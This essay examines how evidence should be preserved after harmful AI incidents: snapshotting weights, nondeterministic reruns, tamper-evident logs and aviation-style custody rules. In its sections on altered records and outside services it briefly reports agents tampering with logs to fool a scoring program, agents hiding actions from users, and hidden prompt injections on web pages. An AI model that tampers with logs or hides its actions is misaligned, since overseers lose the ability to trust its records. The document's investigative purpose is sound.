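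The regulators acted before they had an explanation. EASA called the computer malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", but in the worst case the same fault could have moved the elevators hard enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. The FAA skipped that step because it found the danger "must be immediately addressed". When a repair is cheap and reversible and might prevent a catastrophe, it can be justified without much certainty about the cause.

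### What investigators have found since

A year later, the cause is still partly in dispute. EASA now says that a software update introduced the vulnerability and that the problem appeared on the JetBlue flight, but its July 2026 order still called the malfunction a possible contributing factor. The NTSB uses similar language about the software's design in its report and says the investigation is ongoing.

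The trigger is less clear. SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre, says that there was no burst of high-energy solar particles in late October, and that most experts think a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely flipped a bit in the computer's memory. The SCSC Newsletter (2026), published by a British club for safety engineers, acknowledges that it may seem surprising for a software update to make an aircraft more vulnerable to a hardware event. A possible explanation is that software can check for corrupted values before acting on them, and a new version may check less well.

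Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers note that the French investigators mentioned a switchover between two flight-control computers (ELACs) and not solar radiation. Both explanations may be true, since data corrupted by radiation might cause a switchover or make one go wrong. The computers from the JetBlue aircraft could help show what happened, although a flipped bit in working memory would normally disappear once the power went off.

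The airlines repaired the fleet, and the investigators kept the units that had been on board when the nose dropped. None of these disputes required 6,000 aircraft to keep flying with L104 or to stay on the ground. This is the best answer to the demand that nobody alter a system before it has been examined, because it applies that demand only to the few objects that hold unique evidence.

The Airbus case gives weaker support for instant repair. Airbus issued its alert 29 days after the incident, and aircraft with the vulnerable software carried passengers throughout that time. The repair took about a weekend. Most of the delay came before anyone knew what to repair, and flight data from the incident aircraft helped to narrow the search. Good evidence can therefore speed up the repair of a system's other copies.

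### When does a hosted AI model have a failed unit?

An airline can remove a faulty computer from an aircraft and store it. But a hosted AI model runs on perhaps thousands of the provider's servers, all loaded with the same weights. Any of them may process a patient's data, and often nothing about that patient remains on the server afterwards.

The JetBlue computer's software was the same as in other affected aircraft, so any stored copy of L104 could be used for testing, but its hardware and whatever remained in its memory were unique. The provider of a hosted model can preserve the software by keeping one copy of the faulty version. Whether there is also unique evidence to preserve depends on how the system works.

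When a simple chatbot without memory fails, the only thing to set aside is the request itself: the full text the model received, the model's version and settings, and its answer. If someone logged all of these, an investigator can send the same request to a stored copy of the model. Without a complete log, there is nothing to set aside.

An AI agent with its own memory and container is much more like the JetBlue computer. The provider can stop that agent, keep its memory and files, and start a fresh one for the customer. The same applies to a model fine-tuned for one hospital, or to a tool that runs on the hospital's own server. But if many agents write to one shared memory, stopping a single agent won't protect that memory from the others.

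The sepsis tool is somewhere in between. Its weights are the same in every hospital, but its notes on the missed patients and the protocol it looked up exist only in this one. The provider can roll back the weights everywhere that evening as long as it keeps the old ones, and the hospital can set aside the notes and the protocol. With the GPT-4o update, the fault was in the version that everyone used rather than in any particular conversation, so the evidence to keep would be the withdrawn weights and system prompt, together with a sample of conversations.

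A failure may also come from a damaged processor that corrupts a calculation, in which case the same request would give a normal answer on any other server. A provider that logs which machine handled each request can find the damaged one and remove it. Without that log, the investigator may conclude that the failure can't be reproduced.

### Does speed give companies cover?

One objection to allowing immediate repairs is that a company could destroy evidence and blame the emergency. This objection has some merit, because outsiders can rarely tell how urgent a repair was.

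An urgent repair rarely requires deleting the old version. Mechanics changed the software on thousands of jets in a few days while the JetBlue computers were kept safe. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours, which is normally ample time to copy a few terabytes of weights. An emergency may explain why a company installed a new version immediately, but the company should have to explain separately why the old one no longer exists. It could do so by recording when it learned of the danger, when the fix was ready and how long a copy would have taken.

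Delaying the repair would also do little to stop a company that wanted to hide something. Its logs would still expire after 30 days, and its employees would have more time to remove embarrassing material. Penalties for losing evidence would target that behaviour better than a ban on repairs would, particularly as Rule 407 already stops lawyers from using most repairs to prove fault.

The comparison with aviation fails on outside supervision. NTSB investigators were present when Thales examined its own computers, whereas an AI company can usually choose which version of its system to keep and examine it alone. A fast repair is much easier to trust when someone outside the company can later check the version it replaced.

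In some emergencies, even a short delay for copying will do serious harm, as it would have at Knight Capital. The repair should then come first, even if the evidence is lost. A provider can make such cases rare by storing every version before releasing it, so that engineers don't have to copy the weights while the system is causing harm.

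## The case for copying the system and then repairing it

A model's weights are a file, which can be copied exactly. The provider of the sepsis tool can therefore save the faulty version, repair the live one two hours later, and still give investigators the weights that were in use when the tool missed the patients. Supporters of this approach think most of the conflict between evidence and repair comes from treating software like physical evidence, such as a failed implant that a laboratory can cut open only once.

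Copies have an advantage even over an untouched original. The provider, the hospital and the family's expert can each test their own copy at the same time. Each can retrain the copy, or delete parts of it to see what changes, and then start again from a fresh one. If the evidence couldn't be copied, they would have to agree on one test and watch each other carry it out.

How far this gets an investigator depends on what the copy contains, and on whether running it again reproduces what happened.

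### How to take the copy

Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise system administrators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. They start with the processor and memory, move on to temporary files and disks, and finish with archived backups. Their guide, better known as RFC 3227, long predates today's language models, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun have adapted its order to AI systems. For the sepsis tool, the work would go roughly like this:

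1. Stop sending patients to the tool but leave its servers on, because shutting them down clears their memory. Switch off automatic updates, log deletion and clean-up jobs.
2. Save the contents of the servers' ordinary memory. The memory of the AI chips themselves is usually out of reach unless someone installed special tools before the incident.
3. Export the logs, including the full text the model received for each patient if anyone recorded it.
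4. Copy the protocol documents, their search index, the tool's notes on patients, the system prompt and the settings, all as they stood at one moment.
5. Copy the program, its libraries and the weights.
6. Ask the provider's training team to stop editing the training data and its records.
7. Compute a hash of every file and sign the list.
8. Move everything to storage that the people running the tool can't change.
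9. Load the copy on a separate machine and send it a few logged requests, to check that it works before anyone overwrites the original.

Brezinski and Killalea advise engineers to collect evidence before analysing it, and to collect too much if in doubt. Engineers will want to start by testing their theory of the fault on the live system.

Small mistakes can spoil a copy. Suppose the clock on the laboratory's database runs four minutes ahead of the tool's. A lactate result stamped 3:12 arrived at 3:08 by the tool's clock, before a screening stamped 3:10, but an investigator who didn't know about the difference would conclude that the tool didn't have the result. Brezinski and Killalea therefore want responders to record how far each clock is from standard time. Copying the parts at different times can also mislead investigators. If an engineer saves the protocol documents at 4:10 and the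 search index at 4:30, and a colleague replaces a document in between, the copy will combine documents and an index that never existed together.

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so anyone can recompute it years later to check that nobody has altered the weights since Monday. Someone who can edit both the file and the recorded hash can make them match, so the provider should also send the hash to someone else. It could conveniently include the hash in the notice it sends to the authority at five o'clock.

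The chain of custody is the written record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. Brezinski and Killalea say it should include who found and collected each item, who examined it, how it was stored, and when it changed hands. They recommend tightly restricting access, making unauthorised access detectable, and having analysts work on a second copy. The people who collected the evidence should expect to testify about it, perhaps years later.

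Storage is cheap. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes:

*1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes*

The copy takes about 27 minutes over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing it costs $50 a month, or $1,800 for the three years that an injured person in the EU has to sue. Running the copy is more expensive. If each AI chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone require eleven chips. If the provider saves the file but can't spare those chips, nobody can test the copy.

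In 2002 Brezinski and Killalea complained that reinstalling a machine had become quick and easy, but saving the evidence on it had not. An AI provider that stores every model version before release has largely avoided this problem for its weights.

### Why an exact copy can give a different answer

Investigators might load the copy, send it the record of the patient who died, and find that it raises the alert the original system did not raise. The copy may still be exact, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

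Some of this variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely next word. Answers can still vary at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of its work on OpenAI's developer forum.

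The differences arise because computers round the result of each step in a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the forum post's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A model adds up a huge number of values for every word. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word.

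A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with the number of people using the service. Thinking Machines found that this is the main reason the order varies, in a post quoted by Willison (2025). Many engineers had thought the reason was that parallel calculations finish at unpredictable times. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size makes the chips split up and add the numbers differently. Whether the sepsis tool raised an alert at 3:10 a.m. could therefore have depended on how many other people were using the same server.

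Saving the random seed isn't enough to reproduce the system's output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the randomness of choosing words, which a seed can control, from the numerical effects of batching, which require changes to the serving software.

After Thinking Machines made those changes, batch size no longer affected the calculation, and all 1,000 answers were identical. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this added about 61.5% to the computing needed to run the model, and the team behind SGLang, a program for serving models, later cut the increase to about 34%. A project called LLM-42 makes only selected requests repeatable, so the extra computing goes mainly to those. A third more computing would add little expense at 400 screenings a day, but a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users might well refuse to pay for it in every conversation.

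The repeatable mode has to be on when the incident happens. If investigators switch it on afterwards, their reruns will match each other but may all differ from what the tool originally did.

### Counting failures over many runs

Most systems involved in incidents won't have been running in a repeatable mode. Investigators can still send the same record to the copy many times and count how often it misses the patient. If the tool misses in a proportion *p* of *n* runs, the usual margin of error (for 95% confidence) is about:

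*2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

Here are some invented results for the patient who died, with 1,000 runs for each setup and the hospital's new protocol in place throughout:

| Weights | Alert threshold | Missed alerts in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 20 |
| Old | New | 50 |
| New | Old | 60 |
| New | New | 700 |

The last row is the version that was running on the night of the death. A single rerun had a 30% chance of raising the alert, and an alert might have seemed to clear the tool. A thousand runs put the miss rate at 70%, give or take three percentage points. The runs also show that neither change alone raised the miss rate much. The difference between 50 and 60 misses is small enough to be chance.

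The reruns have to vary in the same ways the live service did. A copy running at temperature zero on an idle test machine, handling one request at a time, might give the same answer 1,000 times. Investigators would learn very little from that about how the copy would answer on a busy server, so they should vary the batch size too.

Investigators need the most runs for borderline patients. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares the probabilities that models assign to possible next words across different chips, batch sizes and prompts. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 varied negligibly, but those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. A tool that assigns sepsis a probability near 1 should therefore raise the alert almost every time. If it missed an obvious case, rounding is unlikely to be the cause, and investigators should look for a difference in the input or the version.

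Rare failures also take many runs to reproduce. If the tool misses a certain kind of patient once in 1,000 screenings, investigators need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

Counting works less well for agents that take many steps. If a rerun has a 98% chance of matching the original at each step, it has a 36% chance of matching through a whole 50-step task. Investigators can shorten the rerun by starting from a saved point just before the harmful action, if the agent's memory and files from that point survive.

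An exact copy doesn't guarantee an exact replay, but investigators usually don't need an exact replay because the log already records that the tool missed the patient. They need the copy to find out how likely the miss was and which change made it more likely. They can answer both questions fairly well by running the copy repeatedly, as long as they have the full input.

### What the copy leaves out

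A hospital whose tool uses another company's model over the internet can't copy that model, and the supplier can change it without notice. *NovaFabric* (2026), a guide to a tool that records the work of AI agents, calls rerunning such an agent a new experiment because the model behind it may have changed. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may get slightly different answers over time, and provides a fingerprint field to help them track changes to its systems. A changed fingerprint can alert the hospital to an update, but the hospital still needs the supplier's help to get the old model back.

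A supplier that does help may hand over the wrong version, by accident or on purpose. A matching hash shows only that nobody has altered the file since someone hashed it. To fill this gap, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an answer and the exact model, settings, retrieved documents and serving setup that produced it. A supplier could do part of this by attaching a signed hash of the weights to every answer. If it later produced weights with a different hash, the hospital would know that those weights weren't the ones used to screen its patients. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider attestation a capability the field still needs to develop.

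The copy also lacks the outside services that the system uses. The sepsis tool gets blood results from the laboratory's database, which an investigator can't restore to its state at 3:10 a.m. The recorded replies are a good substitute unless the copy requests a different test, for which no reply was recorded. An agent that browses the web is harder to replay, because an attacker can plant hidden instructions on a page and remove them the next morning. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording what each tool returned to the agent and the tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after its use.

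Interactions among groups of agents are also hard to reproduce from copies. In the July 2026 incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents in separate sandboxes used the same message board, according to Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators. Even with a perfect copy of every agent, investigators could hardly make the messages arrive in the same order again, and one early message might change what hundreds of agents did next. They could rerun smaller groups and look for patterns, but they would depend heavily on the original messages to establish which agents had influenced others.

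Responsibility can be hard to assign even when investigators have all the messages. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording activity in multi-agent systems, describes a tactic it calls "attribution laundering", in which an attacker spreads the parts of a harmful act across interchangeable agents. Under the usual test of causation, an agent caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If two agents were each ready to send a stolen file, the file would still have gotten out if either one had been absent, so the test wrongly rules out both.

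### Records that the system can alter

Copying starts after the incident, and by then the system may have changed its own records. If a log was falsified before it was copied, the copy will be false too, and its hash will still match. The agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs as part of their effort to trick the program that scored them. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they tried to hide what they had done.

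*HANSARD* therefore calls for recording outside the agents' influence. For the sepsis tool, a separate program on the hospital's network could record each request to the laboratory and each reply in a file the tool has no permission to open. This protects the log from the tool, but an employee who controls the recorder could still leave out, reorder or invent entries.

Several designs from 2026 try to make such changes detectable. Commonly, each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so altering one entry breaks the links after it. Someone who controls the whole log can hide the change by recomputing all the later hashes, unless an outsider already has one of the originals. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) deals with this by publishing hashes on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A company could still keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to the hospital and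 the other to the regulator. They could detect this only by comparing what they had received.

*Agent Flight Recorder* also includes a way to erase data from a log that nobody can edit. The recorder encrypts the entries, and the operator can later destroy the key to make every copy unreadable. The operator has to destroy the key for the whole period, because the software can use it to regenerate the keys for individual entries. A hospital would first have to re-encrypt any entries from that period that it still needed for a lawsuit. Whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveals, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

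An earlier paper on the recording tool, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), describes how an operator can use the tool to remove secrets from a record and attach a signed statement about the removal, so that an auditor can tell a redaction from missing data. The hospital could use this to share its logs with the provider without the patients' names.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's own log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is easier to trust because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator controls how it is opened. The paper proposes keeping both kinds of record for AI agents. A secure chip would confirm which software wrote the log, but not that the software recorded everything it should have.

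Little evidence exists so far on how these recorders perform in real incidents. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested its recorder mainly on artificial workloads, plus five real runs of a coding agent. The experimenters simulated the failures, chose the questions themselves, and compared the recorder with plain text logs rather than a mature audit system. Recording outside the system's reach is still sensible, and a hospital can do a simple version of it with ordinary network tools.

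### What investigators ask for

On 28 July 2026 METR published a post on how independent researchers could investigate an AI system's behaviour after an incident. The Decoder's account of the access METR wants is a useful test of how much a snapshot provides:

| What METR wants to be able to do | Does a snapshot provide it? |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | Yes, if investigators also have the computing power |
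| Read complete transcripts, or use the environments to reconstruct the incident | Only as far as someone recorded or saved them at the time |
| Interview staff | No |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Only if the provider saves the training data as well |
| Retrain the model without parts of the data | No, this also needs the training code and far more computing power |

Running the model matters because the cause of a harmful action is rarely clear from the action alone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a model may do something alarming for a harmless reason, and that researchers who have looked closely at such behaviour have mostly found this to be the case. For example, an agent that deletes a log file may be hiding something, or it may be short of disk space. An investigator with a working copy can give the agent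 plenty of space and see whether it still deletes the file.

METR also wants to know whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. To check the fix, investigators need to compare the faulty and repaired versions. The same comparison would help the hospital, which could run the missed patients' cases through both versions before using the new one for anyone else.

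A search of the training data might show how often similar situations came up in training and whether the behaviour was rewarded. METR would search with prompt-based classifiers, which are language models instructed to flag relevant examples. A snapshot of the deployed system normally excludes the training data, so a provider that wants to explain a failure as well as reproduce it has to save that data separately.

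Copying has its greatest advantage over leaving the system unaltered when an investigation is long, and METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If the provider has a good copy, no patient has to go without the repaired tool because of a 50-day investigation.

Investigators still need permission to use the copy. A provider has good reasons to restrict access, since the weights are valuable to thieves and a faulty model may be dangerous. Encrypting the weights still preserves them, as long as someone keeps the key and investigators can run the model. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access programmes, either on the company's premises or through a special interface with technical support.

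A provider with a perfect copy of a faulty model can still refuse to let anyone else run it. Anthropic and OpenAI have started to give outsiders access to their internal work, but both agreed to do so voluntarily. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews in October 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November, describes a six-week arrangement under which staff of Transluce, an AI research organisation, will work at OpenAI. They will assess OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, not investigate an incident.

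## The case for letting an investigating authority decide

After a plane crash or a death in a mine, the company involved must leave the scene alone, except in emergencies, until a public authority releases it to be altered or used again. Supporters of this approach would treat a harmful AI system the same way. At present, a provider can delete a faulty model before anyone asks for it, or keep a perfect copy and refuse to let anyone run it. Accident law doesn't leave either decision to the company.

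### Five sets of rules

The US aviation regulation *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR, 1988) requires an aircraft's operator, usually an airline, to preserve wreckage, cargo, mail and records after an accident or any of a list of serious incidents. The list includes flight-control malfunctions, so the duty can arise without a crash. Until the NTSB takes custody, wreckage "may not be disturbed or moved except to the extent necessary" to free injured or trapped people, protect the wreckage from further damage, or protect the public from injury.

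The international standard for investigating aircraft accidents and incidents is Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, published the current edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation*, in 2024. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, the country where the accident occurred must take "all reasonable measures to protect the evidence" and keep the aircraft in safe custody for as long as the investigation requires.

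Article 13 of *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) gives EU countries the same duty. Until investigators arrive, "no person shall modify the state of the site of the accident", except for safety, to help the injured, or with the express permission of the authorities in control of the site. A separate paragraph on documents and recordings covers every "person involved", including the companies that designed, built and maintained the aircraft. An equally broad rule for AI would cover the hospital, the provider of the sepsis tool, and the company whose language model the tool is built on.

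US mining has the strictest rule. Under eCFR's *Notification, Investigation, Preservation of Evidence*, a mine operator must telephone the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) within 15 minutes after it knows or should know of an accident. The operator can't alter the site "until completion of all investigations pertaining to the accident" without permission from an MSHA district manager, except for rescue work and a few other emergencies. Section 103(j) of the Mine Act, reproduced in govinfo's *Mineral Lands and Mining*, also requires the operator to take measures to prevent the destruction of evidence that would help establish the cause.

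Australia's federal Work Health and Safety Act applies to workplaces in general. Section 39 requires whoever manages or controls a workplace to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the site of an incident "is not disturbed until an inspector arrives at the site" or until an earlier time that an inspector directs (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). The site includes any equipment or other "thing associated with" the incident.

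| | US aviation | ICAO Annex 13 | EU aviation | US mining | Australian workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must preserve | The aircraft's operator | The country where the accident occurred | That country, anyone at the site, and the companies involved | The mine's operator | Whoever manages or controls the workplace |
| What starts the duty | An accident or a listed serious incident | An accident or serious incident | An accident or serious incident | An accident | A death, a serious injury or illness, or a dangerous incident |
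| Reasons to disturb the scene | Rescue; further damage to the wreckage; danger to the public | Rescue; fire or other destruction; danger or obstruction to the public or to transport | Safety; helping the injured; permission | Rescue or recovery; imminent danger; destruction of mining equipment; permission | Helping the injured; removing a body; making the site safe or reducing the risk of another incident; police work; permission |
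| What to record first | Original positions, in sketches, notes and photographs, if possible | Evidence that might disappear, in photographs or by other means | Evidence that might disappear, in photographs or by other means | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| Who grants release | The NTSB | The country where the accident occurred | The country with custody, once the investigation no longer needs it | An MSHA district manager, unless all investigations are complete | An inspector, though under the federal act the inspector's arrival is enough |
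| Penalty | Under a separate statute, up to ten years in prison for knowingly removing or hiding part of the aircraft | None; left to national law | Set by each member state | Civil penalties under the Mine Act | Up to A$17,000 for an individual and A$83,000 for a company |

### What the exceptions would allow for an AI system

All five sets of rules put rescue and removing immediate danger ahead of preserving evidence. The American exceptions allow people to disturb evidence only as much as the emergency requires. In the sepsis case, if the nurses screen well enough by hand, the hospital could remove the danger on Monday evening by switching the tool off, and nobody would need to overwrite the faulty weights. If the nurses miss more patients than the tool does, the provider could argue that protecting the public requires a repair that night, but that wouldn't excuse it for failing to copy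 the old weights first.

The Australian exception is broader, permitting any action that is "essential to make the site safe or to minimise the risk" of another notifiable incident. Under that wording, a provider could plausibly install a fix without asking anyone and argue afterwards about whether making the copy had been practicable.

Only the aviation rules require people to document what they disturb. An engineer can learn much more from wreckage than from a photograph of it, but can learn as much from an exact copy of a model's weights as from the original. A provider under an aviation-style rule could therefore usually comply by taking a snapshot. The EU regulation comes close to describing such a snapshot when it requires countries to preserve, "by photographic or other means", any evidence that might disappear.

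Mining law also controls the return to normal work. Section 103(k) of the Mine Act, as quoted in Equipment World's *Section 103(k) Shutdowns*, requires the operator to get approval for any plan to "return affected areas of such mine to normal". An AI authority could use a similar power separately from its power over evidence. It might let the provider replace the faulty version immediately, because a good copy of that version exists, but keep the repaired tool away from patients until someone has tested it. In the Waymo case, the cars went on passing school buses after the fix, so a check before full service resumed might have been more useful than any rule about evidence.

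### Evidence without a physical scene

Australia has started to extend its rule to digital evidence. Safe Work Australia's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) explains that businesses understood their duty to preserve a physical site, but the duty needed clarifying for incidents without one. The Australasian Parliamentary Counsel's Committee's *Model Work Health and Safety Legislation Amendment (Incident Notification) 2025* (2025) requires the site to stay "preserved until released by an inspector", so the inspector's arrival no longer ends the duty. It also requires the business to preserve evidence of the incident, "including electronic and digital records and witness details".

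This model law binds nobody until a parliament adopts it. The Australian Capital Territory's version took effect on 19 November 2025, according to WorkSafe ACT's *Incident Notification amendments*. A workplace inspector would probably leave a missed sepsis diagnosis to the health authorities, but the law's wording suits an AI incident better than anything in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act.

The model law also lets an inspector release part of a site. For an AI system, that could mean releasing the live service the same evening and holding the old version. However, this power covers only the site. The amendment doesn't state when the duty to preserve digital records ends, so a business can't tell from the text when it may delete them. That could be a serious problem for a hospital, which must also comply with privacy law.

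The duty applies only as far as is reasonably practicable. Safe Work Australia says preservation may not be reasonably practicable, for example, when it would endanger someone and the business must act immediately, or when the business learned of the incident long after it happened. The hospital's doctor noticed the missed cases after ten days, so the hospital might rely on the second example for any logs that had already expired, but it could not do so for the protocol documents still on its own server.

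### How flight 1282 lost its voice recording

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the most recent two hours of sound, and it continued recording after the landing because nobody pulled its circuit breaker. By the time a maintenance team went to do so, new sound had replaced everything from the flight. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said the agency had encountered the same problem in at least ten investigations since 2018.

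The duty to preserve evidence already covered this recording. The federal rule expressly includes voice recorders, and the EU's Article 13 goes further, requiring those involved to "prevent erasure of recordings of conversations and alarms after the flight". But someone still had to remember to pull the circuit breaker within two hours of an emergency.

A ban on touching the scene could even make such a loss more likely, if people think it stops them from switching off the recorder. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand avoids this confusion by expressly letting people at the scene disconnect or deactivate a voice recorder. The article on *Preservation of evidence* in the EU's directive on marine accidents requires countries to ensure that the parties make every effort to prevent "the overwriting or other alteration" of recorded information. An AI rule would similarly need to require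 the hospital and the provider to switch off automatic deletion, since a provider that left everything alone would lose its logs after 30 days.

Investigators could still establish why the panel blew out. A Portland schoolteacher found it in his garden, and its condition showed that four bolts meant to hold it in place had been missing. But investigators lost the best record of how the crew handled the emergency. Evidence from the factory was gone too. Boeing's workers had opened the panel in September 2023, but the company couldn't find any record of the work, and it kept its security footage for only 30 days. Any video of the repair was therefore gone months before the accident, when nobody had a duty to preserve it.

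In May 2024 Congress required 25-hour voice recorders on newly built airliners and, by 2030, on existing ones. Europe already required them on new large aircraft. A 25-hour recorder gives people a day to save the recording instead of two hours, even if no inspector arrives quickly. The equivalent for an AI system is to keep logs for longer. An airline knows immediately that a panel has blown out, but the sepsis tool failed for ten days before anybody noticed, so a hospital needs a much longer record than an airline.

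### Finding causes without assigning blame

Aviation investigators look for causes and leave questions of fault to the courts. Under the EU regulation, prevention is the "sole objective" of an investigation, and naming a cause doesn't imply that anyone was at fault. The investigating authority must be independent of the regulators that certify aircraft and license pilots, because a regulator's own mistake may have contributed to the accident.

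The regulation also bars anyone from using what people tell investigators, or the cockpit voice recording, for anything other than safety investigation unless a court or other competent authority decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to this and future investigations. Safety recommendations can't create a presumption of blame. In the United States, a federal statute keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual findings.

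These protections should make people more willing to preserve evidence. Pilots who expect prosecutors to listen to the cockpit recording have a reason not to pull the circuit breaker that would keep it from being overwritten, and engineers who expect a fine have a reason to delete damaging files. Both risk less by cooperating if the investigator can't punish them.

The protection covers testimony much better than objects, though, because judges and prosecutors can still obtain wreckage. An AI model's weights correspond to the wreckage, so a provider that fears a claim from a patient's family would still have a motive to get rid of them. A blame-free investigation would mainly help establish what the engineers suspected, when they suspected it and why they chose their fix. Reasoning transcripts are closer to cockpit recordings, but the law protects those recordings for the pilots' sake. A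 language model has no comparable need for privacy, although the patients whose data appears in its transcripts do need it.

The AI Act offers none of this protection. The market surveillance authority that receives a provider's incident report is a regulator, and it may later use the report to start enforcement. If a provider admits in the report that its engineers overlooked a warning, the authority can act against the provider.

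### Weak penalties and disputed powers

If people won't cooperate, the authority has to rely on penalties, and the penalties for disturbing a scene can be small compared with those for causing the accident. Safe Work Australia's *Jurisdictional Comparison Table* (2026) gives a maximum federal fine of A$83,000 for a company that fails to preserve a site. The maximum for the most serious breach of a safety duty, other than industrial manslaughter, is about A$17 million. A company that expects the larger fine could rationally risk the smaller one. In the state of Victoria, the maximum fine for disturbing a site is higher, at A$250,920.

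Actual penalties can be far smaller. OHS Reps' *Good Behaviour Bond for Failing to Preserve Incident Site* reports that Forte Group pleaded guilty to failing to preserve a site in Victoria. The disturbance hadn't affected the investigation, and the company had to pay A$1,500 and promise six months' good behaviour. WorkSafe WA's *Preserving the site of a notifiable incident* reports that the mines inspectorate in Western Australia has found a "concerning number" of incidents in which nobody preserved the site as the law requires. A duty to keep a faulty model would be even harder to enforce, because an inspector can see that someone has moved a machine but may never learn that a checkpoint existed.

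An authority also needs clearly worded powers. In May 2011, falling rock injured a worker in a mine operated by Big Ridge. About two hours later, an MSHA inspector issued an order by phone under section 103(j) of the Mine Act. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes under the Act, records that MSHA then cited the company for continuing to mine in the area without approval and for destroying evidence. Big Ridge argued that the order was invalid. The commission ruled that such an order is valid only when there is rescue or recovery work, the National Law Review reports, and the mine manager had already taken the injured miner out. If an AI authority's power to hold a model depended on a continuing emergency, a provider could make the same argument as soon as it had switched the model off.

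### Where the comparison with wreckage fails

Wreckage is usually a single object that is no longer dangerous, and keeping it in a hangar for a year harms hardly anyone. A deployed AI model exists in many copies, people still rely on it, and its provider may change it every few weeks.

Being able to copy a model mostly makes the authority's job easier. After an air accident, safety investigators and prosecutors may both want a part that a laboratory test would destroy. Under the EU regulation, the investigators need the judicial authorities' agreement to such a test, but may go ahead if they haven't received it within two weeks. Investigators and prosecutors can each have their own copy of a model. As with the Airbus jets, the provider can also repair the live service while the authority keeps the evidence.

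Frequent changes are a bigger problem. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report within 12 months if possible. A provider that releases a new version every two weeks will release about 26 more in those 12 months. The final report may explain a fault in a version that nobody has used for a year, without establishing whether the current version shares it. An AI authority would have to specify which versions the provider must keep, probably including some from before and after the incident, and publish warnings during the investigation. The EU regulation already requires aviation investigators to recommend urgent preventive action at any stage.

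Assigning custody by location is also harder for AI. Annex 13 can give custody to the country where the accident occurred because the aircraft normally came down there. The sepsis tool, however, may harm patients in twelve countries while its weights are stored on a server in a thirteenth. Twelve authorities would then have a reason to investigate, but none would have the model in its own territory. Aviation partly solves this by letting other countries with a connection to the aircraft, such as the one where its manufacturer is based, send representatives to the investigation. For AI, the investigators who most need help would be in countries that have neither the provider nor its servers.

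### Who would investigate?

Aviation keeps accident investigators on standby. The NTSB employs about 400 people. The EU regulation requires each country's authority to have a budget, qualified staff, access to hangars for wreckage, and at least one investigator who can take charge after a major accident. A European Commission report on the regulation lists the need to strengthen investigating capacity, especially in smaller countries, among the main reasons for adopting it. The AI equivalent of a hangar would be a secure computing centre with enough chips to test several versions of a model at once or retrain one.

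Britain has gone further than most countries by creating an investigator for one kind of AI. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to appoint at least one inspector of automated vehicle incidents. Their job is to identify and reduce the risks from authorised self-driving vehicles, not to establish blame, and they have legal powers to obtain evidence. In 2025 the government planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The inspectors could investigate a case like Waymo's school-bus violations, but they would have no authority over a hospital's sepsis tool.

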